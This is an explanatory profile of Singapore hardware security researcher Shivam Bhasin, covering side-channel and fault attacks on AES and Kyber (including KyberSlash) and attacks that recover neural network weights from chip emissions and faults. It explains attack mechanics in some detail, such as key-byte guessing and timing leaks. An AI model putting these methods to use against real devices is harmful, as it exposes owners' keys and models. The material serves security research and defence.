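# Shivam Bhasin: hardware security researcher at NTU Singapore

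## Who is Shivam Bhasin, and how did his career develop?

Shivam Bhasin is a hardware security researcher at Temasek Laboratories, a research institute of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore. He studies how chips leak secrets while they compute, and how an attacker can defeat a chip's protection by causing errors in its computation. Most of this work concerns encryption. He co-authored KyberSlash, a 2024 paper on timing leaks in software for Kyber, a method of agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. From 2018 he also applied the same methods to chips that run neural networks. The best-known result of that work is CSI NN, in which he and three co-authors reconstructed a network from the electromagnetic emissions of the chip running it. In 2025 he co-authored an AI governance paper on whether functions inside AI hardware could let outsiders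 verify how a developer trains its models. Nearly everything he has published is joint work.

### Why a sound cipher can fail on a chip

A cipher is a method for scrambling a message with a secret key. Cryptographers usually judge it by what an attacker could work out from its inputs and outputs alone. AES, the cipher behind most disk encryption and much web traffic, has keys of at least 128 bits, so an attacker who tries every key faces at least about 3.4 × 10^38 candidates. But a chip runs the cipher on transistors, which draw current when they switch. The amount of current depends on the data being processed, which in turn depends on the key.

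A *side-channel attack* recovers a secret from physical behaviour such as timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Early in an AES encryption, the chip combines each byte of the message with one byte of the key, then swaps the result for another value from a fixed, public table. An attacker who knows the messages can record the chip's power use while it encrypts a few thousand of them. Each recording is called a *trace*. The attacker picks one byte of the key and, for each of its 256 possible values, computes what the table would have returned for every message. On many chips, handling a value with many 1s takes measurably more or less power than handling one with few. For the right guess, the number of 1s in the predicted values therefore tracks the measured power from trace to trace, and for wrong guesses it mostly doesn't. Repeating this for all sixteen bytes takes 4,096 guesses,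 rather than the enormous number above.

An NTU press release, *Study finds that hackers could guess your phone PIN using its sensor* (2017), describes an attack that needs no laboratory, which Bhasin studied in a ten-month project he led with David Berend and Bernhard Jungk. They installed an app on Android phones that read six sensors, including the accelerometer, gyroscope and ambient light sensor. Android let apps read all six without asking the user for permission. A phone tilts differently when its owner presses 1 than when they press 9, and Bhasin explained that a right thumb reaching for the 1 blocks more light. The team trained a deep learning algorithm on sensor readings taken while three people each entered 70 random four-digit PINs. When a phone's PIN was among the 50 most common, the algorithm found it within three tries 99.5 percent of the time, compared with a previous best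 of 74 percent.

Blind guessing would succeed in 6 percent of such cases (three tries out of 50), so the sensor data reveals a lot about the PIN. However, the study had only three participants, and the headline figure applies to a shortlist of 50 PINs. The method can in principle identify any of the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, but that is much harder. Bhasin advised that operating systems restrict access to the sensors, and that users choose PINs of more than four digits and add a second form of authentication.

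The PIN study also shows how a *profiled attack* works: the attacker first learns how a device leaks by practising on a similar one. To attack a chip, the attacker buys another of the same model, loads it with known keys, records many traces and fits a statistical model or a neural network to them. After this slow preparation, the attacker may need only a handful of traces from the victim's device to recover its key, provided that the two chips behave alike, which they never do perfectly.

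In a *fault attack*, which is more intrusive, the attacker causes an error in a chip, for example with a laser pulse or a brief drop in the supply voltage, and exploits the result. A well-timed voltage glitch can make the processor skip the instruction that compares the PIN a user typed with the correct one, so that any PIN works. Errors can also expose keys. If an attacker has both the correct encryption of a message and one that went wrong near the end, the difference between the two narrows down the possible keys, and a few such pairs may be enough to identify the right one.

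*Countermeasures* are changes to hardware or software that make these attacks harder. A common one, masking, mixes each sensitive value with fresh random numbers so that the power use at any one moment no longer depends on the secret. To guard against faults, a chip can run a computation twice and release the result only if both runs agree. Both methods require extra time, chip area or energy, and neither gives complete protection. Many of Bhasin's papers present attacks on countermeasures, some of which he helped design.

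This work also applies to products on sale, not just test boards. The programme for *The Evolution of Trust*, a workshop held at NTU Singapore in September 2025, included a talk by Victor Lomné of the French company NinjaLab on side-channel attacks against a Ledger cryptocurrency wallet, Google's Titan security key and the YubiKey 5. People buy these devices specifically to keep keys safe, but NinjaLab turned the weakness it found into a practical way to recover a key.

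### From Uttar Pradesh to Paris and Singapore

Bhasin has a B.Tech in electronics and communications engineering from UPTU, the state technical university of Uttar Pradesh in India, and a master's in the security of integrated systems from ENSM in France, according to RSA Conference's *Shivam Bhasin*, a speaker biography from his Paris years. A later biography from IIT Madras identifies the French school as Mines Saint-Étienne and dates the degree to 2008. He completed his doctorate at Telecom ParisTech in 2011, with a thesis on protecting FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. He published his first papers in 2009, during his doctorate.

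He stayed in Paris as a research engineer. His employer was Institut Mines-Télécom, the group of schools that includes Telecom ParisTech, according to ISPASS, a computer performance conference that ran a hardware security tutorial in 2022. ISPASS also lists him as a visiting researcher at UCL in Belgium in 2011 and at Kobe University in Japan in 2013.

Neither ISPASS nor IIT Madras gives the year he moved to Singapore. He was there by December 2017, when the press release on the PIN study described him as a senior research scientist at Temasek Laboratories. He may have arrived earlier, since a series of his papers on laser fault injection begins in 2016, but a new research topic is weak evidence of a move.

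His title has changed at least once since. In 2022, ISPASS listed him as Senior Research Scientist and Programme Manager for cryptographic engineering at the Centre for Hardware Assurance, part of Temasek Laboratories. An undated IIT Madras talk notice describes him as Principal Research Scientist, running the same programme. The talk is about a software flaw that has a 2022 registration number and that the manufacturer had already patched by the time of the notice, so Principal Research Scientist is probably his current post. NTU's own page on his research doesn't confirm this, because it gives his role in a project but no job title.

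### Temasek Laboratories and the national evaluation centre

That project is a programme in hardware forensics and evaluation. Its third research strand, or "thrust", is NTU Singapore's *Research For Advanced Hardware Evaluation Techniques for Modern Systems*. The thrust's page lists Bhasin as its leader and as co-principal investigator, one of the people who share scientific responsibility for the programme.

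His thrust covers two ways to bypass disk encryption and secure boot, which protect most modern computers and phones. Disk encryption makes stored data unreadable without a key. Secure boot checks the software that starts the device, so that only trusted code can handle that key. Together they should stop a thief who has the machine but not the password. One way to bypass them is a fault attack, which uses a laser, electromagnetic pulse or glitch. The other is a cold boot attack, which works because memory chips briefly keep their contents after losing power. If an attacker chills the memory as the machine switches off, the contents, including encryption keys, last long enough to copy.

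Forensic examiners have used cold boot attacks for more than a decade. Newer kinds of memory made the attacks less effective, and for a while the problem seemed to be fading. NTU Singapore cites recent successes against modern laptops, hardware wallets and implementations of post-quantum cryptography as the reason to study them again. Bhasin had already studied these attacks in two 2021 papers, one on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and one on a commercial device for running neural networks.

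This kind of work needs expensive equipment, and much of Singapore's is now in a shared facility on the NTU campus, the National Integrated Centre for Evaluation (NiCE). NTU and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), the government body responsible for the country's cybersecurity, founded the centre together and opened it on 18 May 2022. Their joint announcement described a one-stop facility where manufacturers can have products tested and certified (CSA Singapore, 2022). Computer Weekly's *Singapore opens security testing centre* put the cost at S$19.5 million.

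The argument for the centre was that few firms can afford the instruments and specialists needed for testing at the highest level of assurance. NiCE therefore offers free membership, lets outside users book its equipment, and has technical staff to help them. It also trains evaluators, partly through a graduate certificate that NTU and the agency had launched the year before. There was already some demand for product testing. By the end of April 2022, manufacturers had submitted more than 200 products for the country's cybersecurity label and 20 for the stricter evaluations under its Common Criteria scheme, according to CSA Singapore.

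Bhasin works on the same campus as NiCE, but his own connection to it is unclear. CSA Singapore did not name him at the launch, NiCE does not mention him in its description of itself, and his biographies give his affiliation as the Centre for Hardware Assurance. One link is Gan Chee Lip, who directed Temasek Laboratories when the PIN study came out, commented on the study for the press, and was director of NiCE when it opened. Bhasin's group develops evaluation techniques and might naturally use an evaluation centre on the same campus, but this is an inference.

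The same caution applies to HARRIS, a workshop on hardware reverse engineering, which means working out a chip's design from the finished chip. NTU and NiCE will host it from 1 to 3 March 2027, its first time outside the German city of Bochum. RC Trust's announcement, *HARRIS takes hardware security to Singapore*, does not name any of the Singapore organisers.

### The people he works with

Bhasin's co-authors come mostly from the places where he has worked, along with Dutch collaborators who are important to his work on AI.

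In Paris he worked on protecting circuits on FPGAs with Jean-Luc Danger of Telecom ParisTech and Sylvain Guilley, who later joined the security company Secure-IC. The three kept working together after Bhasin left. *Shivam Bhasin*, the list of his work in the computer science bibliography dblp, includes a 2018 article by the three of them and five others on a building block of FPGAs whose contents a circuit can rewrite while it runs. A designer can use that feature to strengthen a chip's defences, but a saboteur can also use it to hide a malicious circuit.

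In Singapore, Jakub Breier, Dirmanto Jap and Xiaolu Hou worked with Bhasin mainly on fault attacks, first against ciphers and then against neural networks. The research group Green IC's publication list includes SNIFF, a method the four developed with Yang Liu to reverse engineer a neural network by causing faults in it. Breier had moved to Silicon Austria Labs by 2021 and kept publishing with Bhasin and Hou.

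Anupam Chattopadhyay, an associate professor at NTU, has worked with Bhasin more on the defensive side. Chattopadhyay's fields include chip design automation and cybersecurity, according to IEEE CEDA's *Anupam Chattopadhyay*. Green IC lists the pair's joint design for a secure processor system, ITUS, and dblp lists their 2021 countermeasure that protects ciphers against faults by duplicating the computation. Prasanna Ravi, also in Singapore, is Bhasin's main collaborator on Kyber and related schemes.

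Bhasin wrote CSI NN with Jap and two researchers with Dutch ties, Lejla Batina of Radboud University in Nijmegen and Stjepan Picek. He and Picek have also written a long series of papers on machine learning in profiled attacks, covering which networks learn a chip's leakage best, how to train them, and why they fail when the target differs from the device they were trained on. Picek has since become a full professor in Zagreb, according to NTU Singapore's 2025 workshop programme, and keeps a post at Radboud.

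### Committees and publications

Bhasin has repeatedly served as a programme committee member and as a programme chair for computer security conferences, where security researchers publish most of their work. Volunteers from the field fill both roles. Committee members read and debate the submissions to decide which to accept. Chairs recruit the committee, assign papers to reviewers, settle disagreements and usually edit the proceedings.

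Bhasin sat on the committee of COSADE, a workshop on side-channel analysis and secure design, in 2020 and 2022, according to COSADE's *Committees* pages for those years. In 2021 he and Fabrizio De Santis of Siemens were its programme chairs. He was also on the 2021 committee of CARDIS, a conference with origins in smart card research. He edited the 2023 CARDIS proceedings with Thomas Roche, according to dblp's *22nd CARDIS 2023*.

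The Indian Statistical Institute's *SPACE 2019* page lists Bhasin as programme co-chair of the applied cryptography conference in Gandhinagar, India, with Avi Mendelson of the Technion in Israel and Mridul Nandi. The three accepted 12 full papers out of 24 submissions, according to the publisher's description of their *Security, Privacy, and Applied Cryptography Engineering*. INDOCRYPT 2023, India's main cryptology conference, had four chairs: Bhasin, Chattopadhyay, Picek and Chester Rebeiro of IIT Madras. It barred reviewers from handling papers by close colleagues, including anyone with whom they had written two or more works in the previous three years. Such a rule matters in a field this closely knit, where three of the four chairs were regular co-authors.

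Bhasin has also helped organise events on cloud computing and AI. In October 2025 he and Paolo Palmieri of University College Cork chaired the programme of CCSW, a cloud computing security workshop in Taipei. He helped set up Technion's *Virtual Workshop on Machine Learning & Hardware Security* with Mendelson in 2020, and NII Shonan Meeting's *Cutting-edge AI and Hardware Security*, a seminar in Japan, with Picek and Kota Yoshida in September 2026. Most of the seminar's agenda was about using AI to attack and test chips, but the organisers' overview also covered hardware that reports on AI training, the subject of Bhasin's 2025 paper.

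The CSAuthors bibliography lists at least 231 items by Shivam Bhasin from 2009 to 2025. That is a lot, even for a field where papers are short and author lists are long, but the number of separate results is smaller. The total includes preprints, datasets, special-issue editorials and his thesis, and the same work often appears more than once. For instance, his group's attack on AES running on an ARM Cortex-A72 processor appears as a preprint, a conference paper and a dataset.

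## What has he contributed to the security of cryptographic hardware?

In his doctoral work in Paris, Bhasin tried to protect chips by stopping their power use from depending on their data. He has since spent much of his time on attacks. His later work includes an attack that gets past common defences against fault attacks, a way of training neural networks to read side-channel traces, and KyberSlash, which exploits a timing leak in the official code for Kyber.

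### Circuits that draw the same power for a 0 and a 1

*Dual-rail precharge logic* is designed to keep a circuit's power use constant by carrying each bit on two wires, one "true" and one "false". The pair (1, 0) stands for a 1 and (0, 1) for a 0. Before each step, the circuit sets both wires to 0, which engineers call precharge. It then computes the result, which is called evaluation, and exactly one wire of each pair rises to 1. Because one wire rises whatever the bit is, in theory the power use reveals nothing about the bit.

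Real circuits fall short of this in two ways. First, the two wires of a pair rarely follow identical routes, and charging the longer one takes slightly more current. A designer can draw matching routes on a custom chip. But Danger, Bhasin and colleagues noted in *BCDL Logic design with the best Trade-off Complexity/Robustness* (2011) that the wires on an FPGA are already in place and that manufacturers give little information about them.

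The other leak is early evaluation. An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1. Suppose input A arrives slightly before input B. If A is 1, the gate can switch at once, but if A is 0, it has to wait for B. The gate draws the same amount of power in both cases, but at different times, and a trace records the timing as well as the amount.

Bhasin's thesis, *Logic Level Countermeasures to Secure FPGA based Designs*, which Jean-Luc Danger supervised, examined WDDL, a common form of dual-rail logic. Bhasin found that it also resists most faults. An error on one wire tends to leave the pair at (0, 0) or (1, 1), which isn't a valid bit, so the attacker gets no useful wrong answer. A single design could therefore stop both kinds of attack if the two leaks were fixed. He proposed two replacements for WDDL, DPL-noEE and BCDL, to prevent early evaluation. The thesis also covers unrolling, a separate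 method in which the circuit runs several rounds of the cipher in one clock cycle. Each stored result then depends on more of the key, which makes it harder to guess the key one byte at a time.

In *BCDL*, Nassar, Bhasin and colleagues (2010) put a small synchronising circuit in front of each gate to hold it back until its last input arrives. A global signal returns all the gates to precharge together, before any input changes, so the gates don't need memory to hold their outputs. The team built AES this way on an FPGA and could not find the key with 150,000 power traces, more than 20 times as many as they needed against an unprotected version.

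The protection makes the circuit larger and slower. In the 2011 figures from Danger and colleagues, AES in BCDL used 2,406 lookup tables, the basic building blocks of an FPGA, compared with 792 without protection. The maximum clock speed fell from 122.7 to 73.6 MHz. WDDL took up about five times the unprotected area, but that test used smaller lookup tables, so the comparison is rough.

An attack that failed with 150,000 traces might succeed with a million, and a better attack might succeed with fewer than 150,000. BCDL also didn't address the wiring problem, as Alexander Wild, Amir Moradi and Tim Güneysu of Ruhr University Bochum pointed out in *Evaluating the Duplication of Dual-Rail Precharge Logics on FPGAs*. They noted that DPL-noEE prevents early evaluation only while the gates compute. When the gates return to precharge, each gate's output still drops as soon as its first input changes,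 and earlier measurements had shown that this phase leaks more than the computing phase.

Wild and colleagues also tested a proposed fix for unequal wiring, which places a second copy of the circuit on the chip with the true and false wires swapped to cancel out the differences. They tried it on AES in three logic styles, including WDDL and DPL-noEE, and all three still leaked. They didn't build a BCDL version, so how much its wiring leaks under the same test is unknown. Amouri, Bhasin and colleagues also worked on the wiring in *Countering early propagation and routing imbalance of DPL designs*. They placed paired components side by side and balanced their timing, but they did this on a custom FPGA with 2,048 cells, whereas most designers have to use the routes that a commercial chip offers.

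### An error that stays in memory

Fault attacks that compare a correct ciphertext with a faulty one need precise timing, because the error has to occur in one of the last few rounds of encryption. *Persistent Fault Analysis on Block Ciphers* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2018) described an attack that needs neither the timing nor the comparison. Bhasin was the fourth of the paper's eight authors.

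The attack targets the fixed table that AES uses to replace one byte with another. Many implementations keep this table in memory, so if an attacker changes one entry, the error affects every later encryption until the device restarts or reloads the table. The attacker can make this change well before the victim encrypts anything.

The table has 256 entries, and each possible byte appears in it exactly once. In the paper's example, a single flipped bit changes the first entry from 01100011 to 01100001. From then on the table never returns 01100011, and it returns 01100001 twice as often as it should. In the last round, AES combines each byte from the table with a byte of the key using XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The result is a byte of ciphertext. Since one table value is now missing, one ciphertext value must be missing too. The attacker collects ciphertexts,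 notices that the first byte is never 00101100, and reverses the XOR:

01100011 XOR 00101100 = 01001111

This is the first byte of the last round's key. All sixteen byte positions use the same table, so the same error exposes the other fifteen bytes. An attacker can then compute the original key from the last-round key.

The attacker needs enough ciphertexts to be sure that a value is missing and not merely late to appear. For one byte position, it takes 255 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/255), or about 1,561 ciphertexts on average, for all the other values to appear. Sixteen positions take longer because the attacker has to wait for the slowest. Over 1,000 simulated attacks, Zhang and colleagues needed 2,281 ciphertexts on average and never more than 3,504. The new attack needs far more data than older methods, which sometimes need only one or two pairs of correct and faulty ciphertexts, but it lets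 the attacker time the fault much less precisely.

It also defeats the usual defence of computing twice. If both computations read the same damaged table, they produce the same error and the check passes. A stronger version decrypts each ciphertext using a separate table and releases it only if the original message comes back. This blocks faulty ciphertexts, but some encryptions never use the bad entry. AES looks up the table 160 times per encryption, so the chance of this is (255/256)^160, or about 53 percent. Those encryptions are correct and pass the check, but the missing value is still absent from them because they avoided the bad entry. The attacker needs to observe more encryptions, 4,234 on average.

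Some devices output random data when the check fails, to hide which ciphertexts are genuine. The missing value then appears, but less than half as often as the others. With about 9,300 ciphertexts, Zhang and colleagues could cut the possible keys to around 65,000, few enough to try them all.

For a practical test, they added a double-encryption check to Libgcrypt, a widely used cryptographic library, and attacked it on a Lenovo laptop. The attacking program ran with ordinary user rights and used Rowhammer, a technique that reads neighbouring rows of memory so rapidly that a bit flips in the row between them. After profiling the memory for weak spots, they needed 64 minutes on average to flip a useful bit, though attempts ranged from 3 minutes to almost 4 hours. Libgcrypt splits its last-round table into four, so each flip exposed only four key bytes. Recovering the full key took about 8,200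 ciphertexts. The laptop had an older type of memory and a 2012 version of Linux, so the times are a poor guide to how long the attack would take on a current machine.

In *One Fault is All it Needs*, Pan, Zhang, Bhasin and colleagues found that one persistent fault also breaks masked implementations, however many random values they mix in. Later work widened the range of targets. *Persistent Fault Attack in Practice* (2020), which Bhasin also co-authored, covers AES and PRESENT, a cipher for small devices, and *A Study of Persistent Fault Analysis* extends the method to Feistel ciphers, another large family.

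A persistent fault is easier to detect than a brief one because it remains in place. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a device test its table before encrypting and limit how many faulty ciphertexts it releases. They consider this easy for a lookup table but hard for more complex algorithms. Their attack assumes that the device doesn't count detected faults and shut down, which some secure chips do. It also needs a stored table to corrupt, so it doesn't work on implementations that compute the substitution each time.

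### Adding noise to train a better attacker

Bhasin's work with Stjepan Picek includes profiled attacks that use neural networks, which work well against some countermeasures, such as random delay. A chip with this countermeasure pauses for unpredictable periods, so the same operation falls at a different point in each trace. This disrupts statistical attacks that compare traces moment by moment. A convolutional network slides the same small filters along the whole trace, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs.

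But a large network can also memorise its training data. Every trace contains random fluctuations from the chip and the measuring equipment, and a network that learns these will do well on the training traces but badly on the victim's. In *Make Some Noise* (2018), Jaehun Kim, Picek, Annelie Heuser, Bhasin and Alan Hanjalic tried to prevent this by adding artificial random noise to the traces during training, although noise usually makes side-channel attacks harder.

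Adding noise helps because the network is never trained on the same trace twice. Memorising the fluctuations in a particular trace no longer helps it, while a real leak is still present in the noisy traces. Suppose a network gives output f(x) for a trace x, and training minimises its squared error. If the noise is small and has variance σ², then near a good solution it acts on average roughly like a penalty of σ² × |f′(x)|² added to the error, where f′(x) measures how sharply the output changes when the trace changes slightly. The noise therefore pushes the network towards answers that don't depend on tiny details. Machine learning researchers call this regularization, and had used it in other fields long before.

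Kim and colleagues tested added noise on two networks, one of their own and one that another group had designed for a masked version of AES. Neither network was better on every dataset, but the noise cut the number of traces needed to find the key by orders of magnitude for both. With noise, their own network broke an AES implementation with random delays using only three traces from the target. The benefit held across different amounts of training data and lengths of training.

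The three traces exclude the many thousands needed to train the network. The experiments also used standard datasets in which training and attack traces come from the same device, whereas a real attacker trains on one chip and attacks another. Bhasin, Picek and others studied this difference in *Mind the Portability* (2020) and recommended training on several devices. A follow-up to the noise paper, *Still Making Noise*, appeared in 2025.

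### KyberSlash: a division that leaks the key

KyberSlash requires only a way to time a computation, not a probe or damaged memory. It affects Kyber, which the US standards agency NIST has adopted under the name ML-KEM. When two computers use Kyber to agree on a key, one encrypts a random 256-bit message with the other's public key. The other decrypts it, and both derive the shared key from the message. An attacker can also send ciphertexts and measure how long the recipient takes to process each one.

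Kyber does arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap round at 3,329. It represents a message bit of 0 as 0 and a bit of 1 as 1,665, then adds noise. The recipient recovers the bit by rounding, which the official reference code did by doubling the noisy number, adding 1,664 and dividing by 3,329. On many processors, dividing a larger number takes longer. The noisy number depends on the secret key, so the running time did too.

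The code's developers had taken care over timing and avoided branches and memory lookups that depend on secrets. They could reasonably expect the division to be harmless too, because compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, normally turn division by a fixed number into a faster multiplication. But *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) found that the popular compiler gcc generally keeps the division when programmers ask for compact code, as they often do for small devices.

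Their attack on a Raspberry Pi 2 shows how the leak reveals a key. On that computer, a division takes 20 clock cycles longer when the noisy number is 833 or more. The attacker prepares a ciphertext that makes one noisy number equal 208 − 72s, where s is one of the numbers in the secret key and lies between −3 and 3. If s is 3, the result is −8, which wraps round to 3,321 and makes the division slow. Any other value of s gives a result between 64 and 424, so the division is fast. The attacker can test for other values of s by replacing 72 with other multipliers, and can move on to the next of the key's 512 numbers by shifting the ciphertext. Most of the work is repeating the measurements enough times to average out random variation in the timings.

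This flaw is KyberSlash1. KyberSlash2 is in a safety check. After decrypting a message, the recipient encrypts it again to check that the sender's ciphertext was honest, and the reference code used the same kind of division to compress the result. If an attacker crafted the original ciphertext, the recomputed one depends on the secret key, so a timing leak there is dangerous even though ciphertexts are normally public. The attacker can use the timing to learn which of two possible messages the decryption produced, and enough of these results determine the key.

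| Processor | Flaw | Decryptions timed | Duration | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A7 (Raspberry Pi 2) | KyberSlash1 | up to 1,835,008 | 2 to 3.5 hours | 10 of 10 |
| Arm Cortex-M4, target counts its own cycles | KyberSlash2 | 6,144 | about 4 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| Arm Cortex-M4, second board does the timing | KyberSlash2 | 24,576 | about 20 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| Arm Cortex-A55 (smartphone chip) | KyberSlash2 | 36,864,000 | not reported | 1 of 1 |

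These conditions favoured the attacker. On the Raspberry Pi, the attacking program ran on the same processor as its victim, and in the third row of the table, a cable connected the two boards. Bernstein and colleagues call the cabled setup remote because the attacker runs no code on the target, but none of their demonstrations worked across the internet.

To look for similar mistakes elsewhere, they modified Valgrind, a tool that monitors running programs, to warn when a division uses secret data. They ran it on 1,283 cryptographic implementations designed to avoid timing leaks, along with four of New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. The scan took 87 minutes, and every division it flagged was in New Hope. A second run, which added all the key-agreement schemes in the same collection, flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations. The team examined only a couple of these, and a flagged line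 isn't necessarily exploitable. The tool can also miss problems because it checks only the code that runs, as translated by one compiler.

A stricter method is to label every value in the source code as secret or public and have a program prove that no secret reaches a division. Three of the co-authors discovered KyberSlash1 this way while verifying their own version of Kyber. At first they missed KyberSlash2 because they had labelled the ciphertexts public. The proof covers only the source code, so a compiler can still introduce a leak.

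The maintainers of the reference code fixed KyberSlash1 on 1 December 2023 and KyberSlash2 on 30 December by replacing the divisions with explicit multiplications. At least twelve other libraries followed, including ones from Amazon and Cloudflare, though Bernstein and colleagues didn't check whether those had been exploitable. The team and Kyber's designers agreed to publish immediately because Kyber was not yet a finished standard and few products used the affected code.

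The paper first appeared in June 2024, came out in a journal in March 2025 and won the Best Paper Award at CHES 2025, a leading conference on cryptographic hardware. It has ten authors and no statement of who did what. The public timeline kept by Daniel J. Bernstein and colleagues credits Goutam Tamvada, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Franziskus Kiefer with first noticing the problem, and Bernstein with finding it independently. Prasanna Ravi and Matthias Kannwischer announced KyberSlash2. The timeline doesn't mention Bhasin, but the KyberSlash2 attack reuses settings from a 2021 paper he wrote with Ravi, Chattopadhyay and others. His biographies leave out the National Integrated Centre for Evaluation, but Bernstein and colleagues list him there as well as at Temasek Laboratories, so he was formally affiliated with the centre by 2025.

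## How did his work reach the hardware that runs AI?

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple formula, the activation function, to the total. Training sets the weights and biases, and a company may spend heavily on data and computing to get good ones. If it then sells a camera or a watch that runs the network, every customer gets a chip containing those numbers.

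To an attacker, such a weight is much like a byte of an AES key, because both are fixed secrets that the chip repeatedly combines with inputs the attacker can see. An attacker who recovers the weights can copy the product and more easily design inputs that fool it. The weights may also reveal information about private training data, such as medical records.

### CSI NN: reading a network from its emissions

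In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) set out to reconstruct a whole neural network from outside the chip. Their attacker has legally bought a device and knows only that it runs a neural network. The attacker can feed it random inputs, see its outputs and record its electromagnetic emissions, but has no training data and can't copy the program because the manufacturer has blocked the usual ways of reading the memory. The chip has no side-channel countermeasures, which was a realistic assumption because the team knew of no public neural network software that had any.

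They developed the attack on the ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit microcontroller that gives clean signals, and then moved to a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, closer to the chips in wearables. They opened the chip packages to get a better signal and held a small probe nearby.

The time a chip takes to compute an activation function can reveal which function it is. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds. Softmax, which turns the last layer's results into probabilities, took 724 to 877 microseconds. Two S-shaped functions, sigmoid and tanh, were harder to tell apart because both averaged just under 190 microseconds, but tanh sometimes took only 52 microseconds and sigmoid always took at least 152.

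The emissions also show the network's structure. A series of multiplications looks different on a trace from an activation function, so the team could count the neurons by eye. The boundaries between layers were harder to see. To find them, the team tried to recover a neuron's weights twice, once assuming it was in the current layer and once assuming it was in the next. The wrong assumption gives the wrong inputs, so its predictions match the emissions less well.

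The attacker finds the weights themselves by guessing, as with the bytes of an AES key, but the value to predict is now the guessed weight multiplied by a known input. Suppose the secret weight is 3, and the attacker sends the inputs 5, 11, 21 and 43. The table compares the number of 1s in each predicted product, written in binary, with the measurements, which are invented here:

| Input | Measured emission | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if it is 5 | 1s if it is 7 |
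|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 21 | 5.8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 43 | 2.3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Correlation with measurements | | 0.99 | −0.69 | −0.43 |

The right guess stands out, but a guess of 6 would score as well as 3, because doubling a binary number only moves its digits one place to the left. Most of the team's networks stored weights in floating-point format, where doubling a number changes only its exponent, which the attacker can recover separately.

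Real weights are rarely whole numbers, so on the 8-bit chip the team tried candidates 0.01 apart, using 1,000 traces. They noted that recovering a weight can be easier than attacking a cipher, because a slightly wrong weight still works, while a key with one wrong bit is useless. In one test the attack came close enough, returning 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89.

Once the attacker has a layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer, and continue to the end of the network. The effort grows in proportion to the network's size. Batina and colleagues rebuilt three larger networks this way on the Cortex-M3:

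| Network | Task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Analysing side-channel traces | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons | Reading handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Convolutional network with seven layers | Classifying small colour photos | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The convolutional network needed the most data, around 50,000 traces. The trace-analysis network was a tool for attacking chips. Laboratories that certify security products use such networks and keep them secret. Someone who stole one could use it to attack those products.

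An earlier version of the work, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), included an attack that recovers the network's input from a single trace if the attacker already knows the network. That threatens the device's users more than its manufacturer, because the input might be a medical reading.

Batina and colleagues proposed three defences from cryptography: shuffling the order of the multiplications, masking the weights, and writing activation functions that always take the same time. Shuffling and masking need a source of true randomness, which takes up chip area and time. The team warned that the overheads could be huge but did not measure them.

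The organisers of Top Picks in Hardware and Embedded Security 2020 chose the work as one of the field's notable papers, and the researchers summarised it for them in *SCA Strikes Back*.

### Using faults to change an answer or steal a weight

Bhasin was also working with Jakub Breier and others on fault attacks against neural networks. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) fired a laser at an ATmega328P while it computed an activation function. A well-timed pulse made the processor skip one instruction. With ReLU, the neuron's output became 0 whatever the input. With sigmoid and tanh, the processor skipped a negation, so an output of y became 1 − y for sigmoid and −y for tanh. The team could not get a usable error from softmax, which returned either nothing or invalid values.

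The team then simulated these faults in larger networks that recognize handwritten digits. To change the answer more than half the time, an attacker had to hit at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer if those neurons used sigmoid or tanh, and three quarters if they used ReLU. Even in the smallest of these networks, with 15 neurons in that layer, that means at least eight well-timed faults during one computation. The laser experiment used only one fault per activation function.

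SNIFF uses faults to steal weights instead. Developers often take a public network and retrain only its last layer for their own task. An attacker who knows the public layers can calculate what goes into the secret one. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020), in *SNIFF*, showed that flipping the sign of one product in that layer is then enough to reveal the weight. If the input is I, and the flip changes the output probability from z to z′, the weight is:

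w = (1 / 2I) × ln[(1/z′ − 1) / (1/z − 1)]

For example, if the input is 2 and the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the weight is about 0.20. The formula is exact, and on 11 well-known image networks the error was at most about 10^-13, the limit of the software's precision.

However, the team flipped the signs in software, not on a chip. The attack also requires a separate fault for every weight. The last layer of one network, VGG-16, had 25,088 inputs and ten outputs, so a real attacker would need 250,880 precise faults. Most thieves wouldn't need the exact weights, because in the team's tests, weights correct to two decimal places gave the same accuracy as the originals. Exact weights matter more to someone looking for inputs that only just cause the network to give a wrong answer.

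Among the defences they reviewed, the one with the lowest overhead was a sensor on the chip that detects the disturbance. It adds about 1.1 percent to the circuit's area, and in earlier tests it caught 97 percent of laser faults and all electromagnetic ones.

### From test boards to commercial accelerators

Many edge devices run neural networks on purpose-built chips called accelerators, and manufacturers often don't disclose how these chips work internally. In 2021, Yoo-Seung Won, Bhasin and three co-authors published two attacks on such devices. *Time to Leak* describes a timing attack that carries over from one device to another, and *DeepFreeze* uses a cold boot attack to recover the model.

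Bhasin later turned to faults in the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, an accelerator that plugs into a USB port. *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, which he posted with Jap and colleagues in February 2025, describes tests on a stick running a small network that reads handwritten digits. The team removed the stick's plastic case and fired electromagnetic pulses at the chip with a low-cost generator. They didn't know how the stick arranges its work, and its timing varied from run to run, so they couldn't aim at a particular operation. They fired bursts of 50 pulses to cover the part of the computation they wanted to hit.

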